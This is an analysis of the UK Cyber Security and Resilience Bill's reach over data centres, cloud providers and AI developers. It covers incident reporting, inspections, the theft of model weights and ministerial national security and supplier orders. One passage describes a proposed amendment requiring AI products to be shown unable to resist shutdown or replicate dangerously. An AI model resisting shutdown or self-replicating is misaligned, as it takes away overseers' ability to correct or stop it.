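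Managed service providers matter for AI security because their staff may have enough access to copy a model's weights. An MP argued in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* that the real risk came from privileged access, not size alone. Lord Clement-Jones later proposed an amendment to exclude consultants, help desks and software suppliers that lack such access, which it defined as the ability to change a system's configuration, install software on it or control it as an administrator. This seems a sensible way to narrow the category because it would still cover the providers whose staff are best placed to steal a model.

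A company can fall under two regulators if it provides two kinds of service. A cloud company that rented out AI chips from its own 50 MW data centre would answer to Ofcom for the building and to the Information Commission for the cloud service. The Bill includes measures to avoid regulating the same service twice. For example, a regulator would withdraw a company's designation as a critical supplier once the company met the tests for a digital or managed service provider.

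### Developers that only rent computing

An AI developer that rents all its computing does not run a data centre. It is also usually a customer of the regulated companies rather than a supplier to them, so the critical supplier rules would not normally apply. Its position changes if it sells something to others.

| What the developer does with rented computing | Likely position under the Bill |
|---|---|
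| Trains models, or runs them for its own staff | No duties |
| Sells access to a model over the internet | Possibly a cloud computing service |
| Runs AI agents that maintain customers' IT systems under contract | Possibly a managed service |
| Sells a model directly to a hospital or another regulated company | No duties unless a regulator designates it as a critical supplier |

Selling access to a model is the most important of these cases because large developers earn much of their money this way. Like a cloud service, it is remote and on demand, and the provider can assign more machines to it as customers send more requests. The Bill's examples of computing resources include software as well as servers. But a chatbot customer gets answers and has no control over the computing resources that produce them. A developer that lets businesses build their own software on its model looks more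 like a cloud company than one that offers only a chatbot, but the Bill's wording leaves both cases unclear.

In February, Baroness Lloyd (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the government, that the Bill did not specifically bring large language models or AI companies into scope. This means that ministers had not set out to regulate companies for developing AI, though an AI company could still be covered if it also provides a cloud or managed service.

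### The dispute over AI vendors

Relevant digital services are online marketplaces, online search engines and cloud computing services. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list. According to the note in UK Parliament's 14 August list of amendments, her amendment was meant to probe whether the definition included large language models and chatbots. By 26 August Lord Clement-Jones had added his name to it, and the note in the new list referred to generative AI models and agents instead. Lord Birt proposed a broader change that would bring in software and digital platforms generally.

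A second Kidron amendment would have required any AI product that counted as a relevant digital service to get approval from the AI Security Institute before its release in the UK. The developer would have had to show that the product could not cross certain "red lines", such as resisting shutdown, replicating itself in dangerous ways or helping terrorists attack infrastructure. Together, the two amendments would have made a definition in a cyber security law the basis of a licensing system for AI.

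The argument for including AI vendors is that essential services increasingly depend on their products. If hospitals and energy companies use the same model, a flaw in it could affect all of them at once. It also makes little sense to regulate a search engine but not the chatbot people use instead. Security duties could also require a developer to protect its systems properly, wherever it rents its chips.

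The August amendments did not define "an AI product or service", and the phrase could cover a shop's recommendation tool as well as a frontier model. It would also miss some of the most sensitive systems, because a company counts as a digital service provider only if it provides its service in the UK. A developer still training or testing a model would have no duties over it, even if a British data centre held the weights.

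Lloyd replied that the government could rely on other rules, because data protection, competition, equality and online safety law already apply to AI systems and there is a voluntary code of practice on software security. These laws deal with important harms, but they are a weak substitute for a duty to keep models secure. Data protection law, for example, requires companies to secure personal information, which may do little to stop a thief from copying a model's weights.

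Ministers had shifted their position somewhat by the autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. A week later the government tabled its amendment on AI-related cyber incidents.

Ministers could also bring AI developers into scope after the Bill becomes law. Clause 24 would let them make regulations naming new "essential activities" and choose a regulator for each. Peers have suggested food production, the space industry and services for political parties. Ministers could in principle name the training or hosting of advanced AI models, but they would have to consult first and consider the activity essential. Lord Birt proposed letting them act where an activity had a material effect on the economy or society, or any effect on national security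 or defence. That change would make it much easier to include an AI developer, because ministers could cite the risk of a hostile state stealing its model without having to show that the country already depended on the model.

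## What regulators can inspect and demand to know

An operator regulated under the Bill would have to register with Ofcom, manage its security risks and report serious incidents. Ofcom could demand information and inspect the site to check compliance. The Information Commission would have similar powers over cloud and managed service providers. Both regulators would get their powers from the NIS Regulations, as amended by the Bill. These rules are meant to keep services secure and running, so they would give Ofcom much more power over the building than over an AI model inside it.

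### Registration and security duties

Under the Bill as introduced in the UK Parliament, an operator would have three months from the day the rules first apply to it to give Ofcom its name, its registered or main office address, its directors' names and contact details. It would have to report any change within seven days. The required details do not include the location and size of each site, the tenants or any AI chips, so Ofcom would learn little from registration about what the buildings contain. Ofcom would send its list of operators to GCHQ every year.

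The main security duty is in regulation 10, which already binds companies such as electricity suppliers. A company must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the network and information systems its service relies on. It must also try to prevent incidents and limit their damage. The government's *Summary of the Bill* says these risks include power cuts, equipment failure and human error as well as hacking. A data centre operator might keep its cooling controls off the office network, for example, and test its back-up generators.

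The Regulations don't list the measures a company must take. Ofcom would publish guidance, and operators would have to take it into account. Lord Clement-Jones wanted more certainty, and proposed an amendment in UK Parliament's August list. Under it, a company would have been presumed to meet its duties if it complied with a recognised standard such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Ofcom could have rebutted the presumption on reasonable grounds. The amendment would have spared companies some duplicate audits. Because a company chooses which of its systems an ISO 27001 certificate covers, the amendment limited the presumption to those systems.

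### Reporting incidents

Regulators currently hear about an incident only if it has significantly disrupted a service. The Bill would redefine an incident as any event "having, or capable of having" an adverse effect on the operation or security of network and information systems. A data centre incident is then one that "could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have" any of these effects:

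- a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems relied on to provide the data centre service;
- a significant impact on the continuity of that service;
- any other significant impact in the UK.

The words "could have had" cover near misses. If an intruder got into a site's cooling controls but was removed before changing anything, the operator would probably still have to report the intrusion.

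| Step | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 24 hours after the operator becomes aware of the incident | Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the operator becomes aware | Ofcom, with a copy to the NCSC |
| Notice to customers | As soon as reasonably practicable after the full notification | UK customers likely to suffer harm |

The first notification needs only the operator's name, the service affected and brief details. The second covers the timing, nature and effects of the incident, including effects abroad, as far as the operator knows them. It must also identify any incident at another regulated company that caused this one.

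Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, thought these definitions were too wide. Her amendments in the same August list would have removed "could have had" and replaced "capable of having" with "likely to have". Data centres face attempted attacks all the time, and an operator worried about a fine might report many that failed.

The government argues for early reporting because attackers may sit quietly inside a system before they do damage. Its factsheet gives the example of criminals who hack a hospital and wait before locking staff out. In the Commons committee, Narayan also pointed to the amount of sensitive data concentrated in data centres, according to Parallel Parliament. That is a good reason to report an intruder in a shared building, who might be able to reach several tenants, but a weaker reason to report every failed attempt. The definition of "significant" therefore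 needs to distinguish the two. Gowling WLG expects secondary legislation to set more precise thresholds.

Customers may learn of an incident rather late, because the duty to tell them starts only after the full notification. The notice must describe the incident and explain why it is likely to harm the customer. Business Quarter reported in late November that companies would also have to keep customers informed as an incident developed, but the Bill as introduced contained no such duty.

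The notice may also fail to reach an AI developer. In the earlier example of the American developer renting chips near London, the operator's customer is the cloud provider. The cloud provider would be legally required to warn the developer only if the provider itself had a reportable incident and the developer counted as a customer "in the United Kingdom". A large developer would probably insist on a warning in its contract, but a smaller one might lack the bargaining power.

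### Whether the theft of model weights would count

Suppose a thief hacks the door system, walks into a data hall and leaves with a storage drive containing a model's weights. The operator relies on the door system to provide its service, so this would clearly be a data centre incident, even if every server kept running.

A thief could log in remotely to the developer's storage with a stolen password and copy the weights. The building's own systems would keep working and the service would continue, so the theft could count only as "any other impact" that is significant in the UK.

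Those words are wide enough to include it. They don't require an interruption or specify whose systems must be affected. The rule on telling customers supports this reading, because it requires the operator to consider whether the confidentiality of a customer's data is likely to be compromised. But the impact must be in the UK. If the stolen model belongs to a Californian company, the commercial loss may fall almost entirely in California. Ofcom would then have to point to some effect in Britain, such as a risk that criminals would use the model against British companies.

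Even on the wide reading, an operator has to report only what it is aware of. The Bill does not require it to monitor its tenants' traffic, so it would probably find out about a remote theft from the tenant or from the news.

The cloud provider has a clearer duty, because the weights are stored on systems that it uses to provide its own service. It must report an incident that has affected those systems if the impact in the UK is significant, or likely to be. The factors for judging significance include whether the confidentiality of users' data is at risk, any effect on the economy, and the number of users affected. The number of users is a poor measure of the impact of a model theft, because a theft from one developer affects one user, even though the model may have cost hundreds of millions of pounds to train.

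The developer is the company most likely to notice the theft, but the ordinary regime doesn't require it to tell anyone if it only rents computing and provides no regulated service.

### Information notices

An information notice is a written demand for information or documents. Regulators can already send one to the companies they regulate, and to others mainly to find out whether they should be regulated. The Bill would let Ofcom send one to anyone who appears likely to have information that Ofcom "reasonably requires" for its functions under the NIS Regulations. A tenant, a chip supplier or an AI developer could therefore receive a notice without being regulated itself.

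CNI status leaves an operator free to refuse to say which tenants have AI chips. With this change, Ofcom could require an answer if it needed one to assess the site's security, and a confidentiality clause in the tenant's contract would be unlikely to excuse a refusal.

The Bill would also let Ofcom require a company to "obtain or generate" information, or to collect and keep records that it would not otherwise keep. If Ofcom had a security reason, for example, it could tell an operator to record the power used in each hall every hour. Those records would show roughly how heavily an AI cluster was being used, though not what it was doing.

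A notice must describe the information, explain why Ofcom wants it, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of ignoring it. Ofcom does not need a warrant or court order to issue one. It could publish a notice addressed to a whole category of companies, such as all those renting out AI chips from a particular site.

The power extends to companies based abroad and to information stored abroad, so an American developer could not refuse just because its records were in Virginia. Collecting a fine from a company with no British assets would be harder, so Ofcom might learn more by asking the operator or the cloud provider for whatever they held.

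The most important limit on a notice is its purpose. Ofcom's functions concern the security of data centre services, so it could ask a developer whether malicious software had spread from its servers to the building's controls, but it would struggle to justify asking whether the developer's model could help someone make a weapon. Model weights are information in the ordinary sense, and the Bill does not expressly exclude them from a notice, but it is hard to think of a case in which Ofcom would reasonably require a copy.

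### Inspections

Regulation 16 already lets regulators inspect companies that provide essential services, and it would apply to data centre operators once they came under the rules. Ofcom could inspect an operator itself, appoint someone else to do it, or direct the operator to appoint an inspector Ofcom had approved, so a specialist cyber security company might do much of the work. Ofcom wouldn't need to suspect a breach, because regulators can inspect a company simply to check that it is complying.

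Under regulation 16, an inspector can enter the company's premises, other than a private home, at any reasonable time if there are reasonable grounds to believe entry may be necessary or helpful. The regulation does not require a warrant or mention the use of force. If an operator refused entry, Ofcom's obvious response would be an enforcement notice or a fine.

Once inside, an inspector can:

- require the company to preserve or produce relevant documents, information and equipment;
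- copy or remove documents, and examine or remove equipment;
- take statements from anyone;
- carry out tests, or direct the company to do so;
- take other action that is appropriate and reasonably required for the inspection.

A test might involve switching to back-up power or trying to break into the building's control systems. Before removing equipment or ordering a company to leave it untouched, the inspector must take proportionate steps to ensure the company can still meet its duties under the Regulations. This protects the operator's ability to run a secure service, but gives less protection to a tenant, whose AI training run might stop if an inspector took away a server.

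The Bill would add a requirement for Ofcom to warn the company, before an inspection, of the possible consequences of not cooperating. It sets no minimum notice period, so Ofcom could apparently give the warning on arrival. The Bill would also limit inspections to premises, equipment and people in the UK, but inspectors could demand documents stored anywhere. For example, an inspector near London could demand maintenance records kept on a server in Ireland, but couldn't go there to examine the server.

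Legally privileged communications are exempt from both inspections and information notices. These are communications between lawyers and their clients, and material prepared for legal proceedings. The exemption doesn't cover trade secrets. An engineer's report on a weakness in the door system would not become privileged just because the company marked it confidential or later sent it to its lawyers.

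Companies designated as critical suppliers would face fewer of these powers. The Bill as introduced lets regulators send them information notices but does not extend the inspection power to them. Ministers could fill that gap later under clause 31, which would let them make regulations giving regulators powers to search premises and seize documents or other items. The regulations could require a warrant but would not have to.

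Regulated companies would pay for most of this supervision. A company already has to meet the reasonable costs of its own inspection if the regulator asks. The Bill would also let Ofcom set up a charging scheme to recover its wider costs, including enforcement. Ofcom could charge a company even in a year when it took no action involving that company. It would have to consult on the scheme and publish what it collected and spent. The government estimates that the legislation as a whole will cost less than £150 million a year.

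### Whether these powers cover a tenant's systems

The NIS Regulations define network and information systems broadly, to include any device that automatically processes digital data under a program, along with the data it holds for its own operation or use. A tenant's AI server plainly fits this definition. The model weights on it probably do too, because the server needs them to run the model.

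The limit comes from the security duty, which covers only the systems that the operator's own service relies on. That service does not rely on a tenant's AI servers, because the building would work just as well without them. Gowling WLG likewise reads the requirements as focusing on the operator's own networks and systems. Westminster Brief reports that a minister told the Lords the aim was to make data centres "secure their networks".

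There is some overlap, because an operator that provides locks, cameras and guards must protect the systems behind them. Ofcom could therefore check whether a stranger can reach a rack of AI chips, but it could not use the same duty to make the operator check whether the developer had encrypted its weights.

An inspector's powers over equipment are less clear. Regulation 16 refers to equipment relevant to the inspection and does not say that the company must own it. If malicious software spread from a tenant's server into the cooling controls, that server would be relevant, and there is a good argument that an inspector could examine it. But the operator might not have the passwords, and an encrypted drive would reveal little without the key.

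Entry could also be disputed. The power covers the regulated company's premises, which include a shared hall where customers install their own racks. But a tenant whose lease gives it exclusive possession of a hall could argue that the hall is its own premises and can't be entered as part of an inspection of the operator, and the Bill doesn't settle the question.

Server logs raise fewer difficulties because Ofcom could send an information notice directly to the tenant, though the request would still have to relate to the security of the data centre. A log of who connected to the building's management system would qualify, but a log of customers' questions to a chatbot almost certainly would not.

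The Information Commission could inspect systems closer to the model. If the tenant is a regulated cloud provider, its service relies on the servers and storage that hold the weights, so the Commission could inspect how the provider controls access to them, test its defences and find out which employees could copy a customer's files. These powers are for checking the cloud provider's security, so the Commission would have no general right to test what the model could do. If the tenant is an unregulated developer with its own chips, neither regulator could inspect the developer's security under the ordinary regime.

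Ministers could narrow this gap through regulations. Clause 29 would let them make rules about systems "associated" with those an essential service relies on, if compromising one would be likely to put the other at greater risk. The rules could cover a tenant's servers connected to the building's controls, but a cluster the tenant had kept properly separate would be much harder to include.

### Enforcement, penalties and appeals

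If Ofcom had reasonable grounds to believe that an operator had broken its duties, it could serve an enforcement notice setting out what the operator must do. The operator would first have a chance to respond. The notice could require action outside the UK, such as changing how an overseas support team connects to the site. If the operator ignored the notice, Ofcom could ask a court for an injunction.

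Ofcom could also serve an enforcement notice on an unregulated company that failed to answer an information notice. A developer with no security duties under the Bill could therefore face a fine for refusing to provide information.

The current maximum fine is £17 million. The Bill would replace it with two limits, each based on worldwide turnover where this gives a higher figure:

| Type of failure | Maximum penalty |
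|---|---|
| Failing to register, or to copy an incident notification to the NCSC | £10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Failing to manage security risks, report an incident, answer an information notice or cooperate with an inspection | £17 million or 4% of turnover |

For the more serious failures, the maximum fine depends on turnover once turnover passes £425 million. A cloud company with a turnover of £100 billion could be fined up to £4 billion. Any fine would have to be proportionate and take account of the harm, the company's efforts to put things right and its record. Regulations under Part 3 of the Bill could set a maximum of up to 10% of turnover for breaches of the new requirements they created.

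These penalties apply to companies. In August, Baroness Morgan of Cotes proposed letting regulators also fine senior executives who had consented to a failure or caused it by neglect. This might make executives at a large cloud company more careful, since even a big fine on the company would fall mainly on shareholders.

A company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal against an enforcement notice or penalty. It can argue that the regulator got the facts or the law wrong, failed to follow the required procedure or acted disproportionately. The Bill would also let a critical supplier appeal against its designation.

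The appeal provisions don't cover information notices or inspections. A company that thought Ofcom had asked for too much would have to refuse and appeal to the tribunal against the enforcement notice that followed, or apply to the High Court for judicial review. A tenant whose server was removed during an inspection of its landlord could not appeal to the tribunal, and judicial review may be too slow to save a training run.

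### Who else could see the information

The Bill would let regulators share information they obtain, including what a developer gives Ofcom, with each other, the Secretary of State, law enforcement, the NCSC and any other UK public authority. They could do so for national security purposes, to prevent or investigate crime, or to help a regulator carry out its functions. Most disclosures would have to be relevant and proportionate to their purpose.

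The definition of a public authority covers MI5 and probably the AI Security Institute. If Ofcom found evidence that a foreign state had tried to steal a model, it could pass it to both. The institute would then get information that it has no power under the Bill to demand itself. Ofcom could also tell the Investment Security Unit if it found that a company of concern had taken control of a cluster.

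Regulators could share information with the Secretary of State to help develop policy on cyber security, national security or the availability of data centres. The Bill as introduced does not apply its express "relevant and proportionate" test to this sharing. Ministers could use the information to gradually work out where AI chips are, if a regulator had first obtained it for its own functions.

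Sharing information would not breach a duty of confidence, so a confidentiality agreement between a developer and its cloud provider could not block it. But the Bill preserves the restrictions in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance and the interception of communications. People who receive information from a regulator could pass it on only for listed purposes or with consent.

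The Bill originally let regulators share information with public authorities in any country if those authorities' work corresponded to the British regime or concerned national security or crime. According to Telecompaper, the government moved in October 2026 to restrict international sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

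This would stop a regulator from using the power to send details of a British AI cluster to China, but it would also exclude allies such as Japan and South Korea. An American developer's information could still go to the US government, which might welcome a warning of an attack on one of its leading AI companies. A European developer might be less happy for the US government to have details of how it protected its model. Once a foreign government had the information, a British regulator would find it difficult to enforce the Bill's limits on passing it on.

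Ofcom and the NCSC could also make an incident public, or Ofcom could direct the operator to do so, if this would help to manage the incident or was otherwise in the public interest. They would have to consult the operator first and leave out anything that might harm a regulated company's security. Commercial harm would not prevent publication, and neither the duty to consult nor the security exception mentions an unregulated tenant.

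The powers to share information would start two months after Royal Assent, according to the government's factsheet, but the data centre and incident reporting rules would take effect only after further regulations are made. Existing regulators could therefore begin sharing what they know about cloud providers well before any operator has to register with Ofcom.

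## National security orders to data centres and about their suppliers

Ofcom could make an operator improve its security only by enforcing duties already set in law. Part 4 of the Bill would let a minister give a company a specific order when national security was at risk. A national security direction would require a company to do or stop doing something because of a threat to its computer systems. A vendor-related direction would cover a company's use of a particular supplier's goods, services or facilities.

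Clause 43 of the Bill has covered national security directions since the Bill was introduced. The government proposed vendor-related directions in 64 amendments on 24 August 2026, most of them small changes to make the rest of Part 4 consistent. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) contains the full text as of 4 September. The new clauses come before clause 43, so that clause will probably have a different number in the Act. The two Houses were still exchanging amendments in early December, so the final wording may differ in other ways.

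### Who could receive a national security direction

Under the original clause 43, ministers could direct only regulated companies, such as data centre operators and cloud providers. The September text adds companies that ministers name in regulations. A minister could name a company if it carried on an activity the minister considered essential to the economy or daily life, or if it supplied goods or services without which such an activity would risk disruption. A named company would have to obey directions but would not have the ordinary duties to register and report incidents.

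The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport explained the change in an August memorandum published by UK Parliament. Some important companies already follow another regulator's cyber security rules, but those rules may not let ministers issue orders. Applying all of the NIS Regulations to these companies would burden them for little benefit. The department called the test for naming a company a "high bar", but how strict it is depends largely on the minister, who decides what counts as essential.

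The ordinary regime mostly leaves out AI developers that rent all their computing. But a minister could name such a developer, and then direct it, if hospitals or electricity companies came to rely on its model. A company that was still training its first model and had no customers would be harder to name, because nobody's daily life would yet depend on it.

Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations before a minister could make them. In an urgent case the minister could make them at once, and they would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Longer parliamentary breaks do not count towards the 28 days, so regulations made just before the summer recess could stay in force well into September without a vote. If they lapsed, anything already done under them would remain valid.

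### The threat that would justify an order

A minister would have to believe that an actual or potential compromise of the company's systems put national security at risk. These are the systems the company relies on for its essential work, and others closely connected to them. In the September text, "compromise" covers unauthorised access, anything that makes such access possible, loss of data, any threat to the confidentiality of data, and anything that makes a system unavailable or unreliable. There need not be an attacker, so a serious fault in the cooling controls of a data centre used by the armed forces might be enough.

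The UK government's factsheet on the power describes hackers who get into a network and prepare for later disruption. If that happened in Britain now, ministers could advise the affected companies but could not order them to act. For example, an operator might want to wait until a planned maintenance weekend to close off an intruder's access, while the NCSC wanted it closed that night.

The order would also have to be necessary and proportionate. If a software update would remove the intruder, a minister could hardly justify closing the whole site for a month. But the minister would make this judgement, and nobody outside government would have to approve the order first. The text does not define national security, and British statutes rarely do.

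Under clause 43, a direction could, for example, require a company to manage its systems in a particular way, limit the effect of an attack on essential services, or appoint a "skilled person", meaning an outside expert in cyber security. The minister would have to approve the company's choice of expert in writing. Lord Holmes of Richmond wanted ministers to define in regulations what expertise such a person must have.

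In February the Liberal Democrat MP David Chadwick proposed adding an express power to order the removal, disabling or modification of hardware and software, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). A minister could probably order this without the amendment, because the clause allows an order to require any "particular thing" and the things it lists are only examples.

### How ministers would issue and enforce an order

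The minister would normally consult the company before giving it a direction, unless doing so would harm national security. A tenant has no equivalent right under clause 43. An operator could therefore receive a direction affecting a tenant's servers, and discuss it with officials, before the tenant knew about it. Lord Clement-Jones proposed at least eight weeks of public consultation before ministers directed a category of companies, with a shorter period in urgent cases. His proposal did not cover national security directions to a single company.

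Directions have no maximum duration. Clause 54 covers review and lets the minister change or revoke a direction, but a company could remain under one for years. The minister could also forbid the company to reveal the direction's contents, or even its existence.

Clause 55 would require ministers to lay national security directions before Parliament unless publication "would be contrary to the interests of national security", as an MP put it in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53*. The MP asked what part the Intelligence and Security Committee, the MPs and peers who oversee the intelligence agencies, would play in checking secret orders.

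In a letter of 19 February, a minister said that ministers would by default lay directions before Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). If secrecy prevented that, they could let people read the directions in private rooms or brief individual shadow ministers. MPs complained that this differed from an assurance they had received nine days earlier. The letter said only that ministers "could" use these alternatives, so a future minister could choose not to.

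The minister could tell a regulator, normally Ofcom for a data centre, to monitor whether a company was complying with a direction. The Bill also provides for information gathering and inspections. The inspections would be wider in one respect than Ofcom's ordinary ones, because they would check compliance with the direction. If a direction required an operator to cut the link between a tenant's servers and the building's controls, an inspector could check that link even if the ordinary security duty did not cover it.

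A company suspected of disobeying would first receive a notification of contravention. The minister could then issue a confirmation decision, a formal finding that could require the company to put things right and pay a penalty. The Bill as introduced set the maximum penalty for disobeying a direction at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The government's amendments would apply the same penalty clause to vendor-related directions without changing the amounts.

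The percentage sets the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes £170 million. A cloud company with a turnover of £100 billion could be fined up to £10 billion, compared with £4 billion for the most serious failures under the ordinary regime. The maximum for a small operator would be £17 million under either regime.

Clause 53 would let ministers direct the regulators too. If Ofcom were reluctant to prioritise inspecting a suspected site, a minister might be able to order it to do so on national security grounds. Ministers and regulators could share what they learned under Part 4 with each other, the NCSC and similar authorities abroad. In October the government promised to limit overseas sharing to close partners, but Telecompaper described the promise only in general terms, so it is unclear whether it covers information gathered through a direction.

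### Orders about a particular supplier

A national security direction depends on an actual or potential compromise of the company's own systems. A vendor-related direction would instead require the minister to consider that the company's use of a supplier's goods, services or facilities in connection with its important systems created, or could create, a risk to national security. The minister could give one even if the goods worked perfectly and nobody had misused them. Baroness Lloyd, the cyber security minister, said the powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises" (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

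Here too the order would have to be necessary and proportionate. It could require a company to:

- stop using a product or service, or use it less;
- refrain from installing equipment or taking up a new service;
- remove, disable or modify equipment already in place;
- provide information, including evidence that it had complied;
- bring in an approved expert to help it comply.

The supplier could be British or foreign. In June MPs voted by 258 to 151 against a clause that would have required the government to keep a register of states that pose a threat, for use with the direction powers, according to Valerie Vaz MP. Without a register, ministers can act against a company from a friendly country or a British company under foreign influence, but buyers have less warning of which suppliers to avoid.

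An order could also require action outside the UK. For example, ministers might order a British cloud provider that they had named in regulations to remove a supplier's equipment from its site in Norway, even though the Bill's data centre duties apply only within the UK.

Ministers could not use this power straight after Royal Assent, because they would first have to make regulations naming the companies, or types of company, that could receive vendor-related directions. This applies even to companies already regulated under the NIS Regulations, so an operator could not receive a direction merely because Ofcom was responsible for its data centre. The department also promised in its August memorandum not to use the power until further regulations had set a timetable for the government's decisions, but the clause doesn't legally require ministers to wait for that timetable.

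The timetable matters because a company may need to replace equipment quickly. Ministers plan to begin with a voluntary scheme, in which a company worried about a supplier can refer a purchase to the government and wait for an answer. The time allowed for that answer would pause in some circumstances, such as when the company was late in responding to a request for information. An AI company that had ordered several thousand chips would want an answer before it paid for or installed them.

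Regulations could later make referral compulsory for certain purchases, selected by type, value, importance to an essential activity or the identity of the supplier. Ministers could, for example, require cloud providers to refer any purchase of AI chips worth more than £50 million. The department thinks a voluntary scheme is enough for now. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve a compulsory scheme, and the minister would have to consider it "necessary or expedient" for national security, which is a fairly easy test to meet.

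In August the government had not decided which department would be responsible for the powers in Part 4, so its amendments give them to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, as well as to the Secretary of State.

### Comparison with the ban on Huawei

The government modelled directions about vendors on the law it used to remove Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, from Britain's 5G mobile networks. Ministers announced the removal in July 2020, before they had the power to enforce it, which Parliament gave them in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. In October 2022 ministers designated Huawei as a supplier of concern and ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. They published both the designation and the order.

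| Step | Telecoms law | Vendor-related direction |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the supplier | A minister formally designates it as a risk | No designation; the order names the supplier |
| Who can receive an order | Companies that provide public telecoms networks and services | Companies that ministers have named in regulations, in any essential sector |
| Consultation | Normally the telecoms company and the supplier | Normally the recipient and the supplier, unless this would harm national security |
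| Copy of the order for the supplier | Required | Not required |
| Publication | Copy laid before Parliament unless this would harm national security | Public notice naming the recipient, though ministers can withhold details |

The biggest difference from the telecoms law is that the new clauses don't require ministers to designate a supplier first. Ministers had to make a case against Huawei itself before telling each network what to do about it. Under the new clauses, they could order one cloud provider to stop using a supplier without making any general finding about that supplier.

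Ministers would normally have to consult the supplier about the planned order, but they could skip this step on national security grounds. They could also forbid anyone they consulted from revealing the consultation. Because ministers would have no duty to send the supplier the finished order, as Martin pointed out, the supplier could lose a large customer in Britain without learning why.

The new system would be more open than the telecoms law in one respect. Ministers would have to publish a notice for each order, summarising its effect and the reasons for it, which the telecoms law does not require. They could leave out anything that might unreasonably harm a company's commercial interests or that would be contrary to national security. The public might therefore learn that a data centre operator had received an order, but not which supplier it concerned.

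Vendor-related directions would not have to go before Parliament individually. Ministers would publish an annual report giving the number of orders, the types of service affected and how many orders they had changed or revoked. Viscount Camrose and two other peers proposed that the report also show which orders came from compulsory referrals and why ministers had made them.

There are good reasons to keep some orders secret, since naming a supplier could reveal how the intelligence agencies found a weakness or warn a hostile state to use its access before losing it. But secrecy also leaves the supplier's other customers at risk. If ministers secretly ordered one cloud provider to remove a supplier's network switches, nine others using the same switches would need a warning too. The NCSC could warn them privately, provided officials knew who they were. The Huawei ban avoided this problem because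 the whole industry could read the order.

### What the orders could do to an AI cluster

Ordering an operator to tighten physical access would be straightforward. Suppose the intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state planned to send someone into a colocation building to steal a developer's model weights. The electronic locks are the operator's own system, so a national security direction could require the operator to change them, check visitors more carefully or keep a guard outside one hall. These measures would not interrupt the tenant's work, so ministers could easily show that they were proportionate.

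Ministers' power to order an operator to disconnect a tenant would depend on where the danger came from. If hackers had taken over the tenant's servers and were using them to attack the building's controls, the operator's own systems would be at risk. Ministers could then order the operator to cut the tenant's connection, and perhaps the power to the tenant's racks, until the hackers were gone.

If the tenant were a foreign AI company that the government did not trust, ministers would struggle to identify a compromise of the operator's systems, because the building would be working properly and nobody would have attacked it. A vendor-related direction would not fit either. It applies to things that the recipient uses from a supplier, and the tenant only buys space and power from the operator. This is a large gap for hosted AI, because the company that worries ministers may well be a customer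 of the regulated operator.

Ministers could try to address the gap by naming the tenant in regulations and giving it its own direction. They would still have to show that the tenant did essential work or supplied something essential, and that its systems or suppliers created a risk. This would be difficult to show for a foreign developer whose British customers were mostly students using a chatbot.

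The supplier power does work in the opposite direction, because a data centre is a "facility" that its operator provides to tenants. If ministers distrusted the operator, they could order a cloud provider they had named in regulations to move its equipment out of the building. An AI developer renting chips from that provider would have to move too, without receiving an order itself.

An order to remove a make of chip would resemble what the government did with Huawei, but it would have to be addressed to a company that uses the chips. A cloud provider uses the chips it rents out, so ministers could order it to remove them or to stop buying more. A colocation operator doesn't use its tenants' chips in any ordinary sense, so an order to the operator could cover its own batteries or cooling equipment, but probably not a tenant's rack.

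A chip ban could also be very expensive. Telecoms companies got more than five years to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks and could buy replacements from other suppliers. The text requires only "a reasonable period" for each step. A cloud provider that had built a cluster around one company's chips might need new servers, network equipment and software as well. Ministers would find it easier to justify banning future purchases, or separating suspect equipment from sensitive work, than ordering the immediate removal of thousands of working chips.

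The power may be better used to restrict remote maintenance. If a cloud provider paid a foreign company to maintain its AI servers remotely, a vendor-related direction could end that company's access or limit what its engineers could do, while the chips kept running. This would cost much less and would close a serious route for stealing model weights.

Ministers could also order a hospital trust or an energy company to stop using a foreign AI model, if they had named it in regulations. The model would count as a supplier's service whether it ran in Britain or abroad. The developer would lose that customer, but the order would not require it to delete the model's weights from a British data centre or stop serving other customers.

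Models that anyone can download are harder to classify. A hospital might copy a foreign developer's published weights and run them on its own servers, with no contract or further contact with the developer. It is unclear whether free weights count as "goods, services or facilities provided by another person". A court might well decide that they do, since the hospital would be relying on something the developer had made and published. If the hospital had fine-tuned the model on its own data, or had got it from a British software company that had fine-tuned it, the minister would also have to decide whom to name as the supplier.

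### Whether a minister could demand data or model weights

Both kinds of order can require a company to provide information, and neither clause expressly protects a tenant's data or model weights. But an order would have to address the risk that justified it. After an attack on an AI cluster, a minister might reasonably demand records showing who had entered the data hall or connected to the servers. A demand for the model weights would be harder to justify, because giving officials another copy would not normally make the model safer.

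A colocation operator could do little to meet such a demand, because it usually lacks the tenant's passwords and encryption keys. It could perhaps unplug a server and hand it over, but the text does not specify whether a minister could require an operator to hand over property it doesn't own.

The cloud provider is better able to comply because it stores the weights and may also manage the keys. A minister could more plausibly order it to protect the weights than to surrender them. If an intruder had reached the storage, the minister might order the provider to block large transfers out of the building, or to keep an unaltered copy of the affected files for investigators. Requiring a copy comes close to demanding the weights, and whether it was lawful could depend on who held the copy and what they could do with it.

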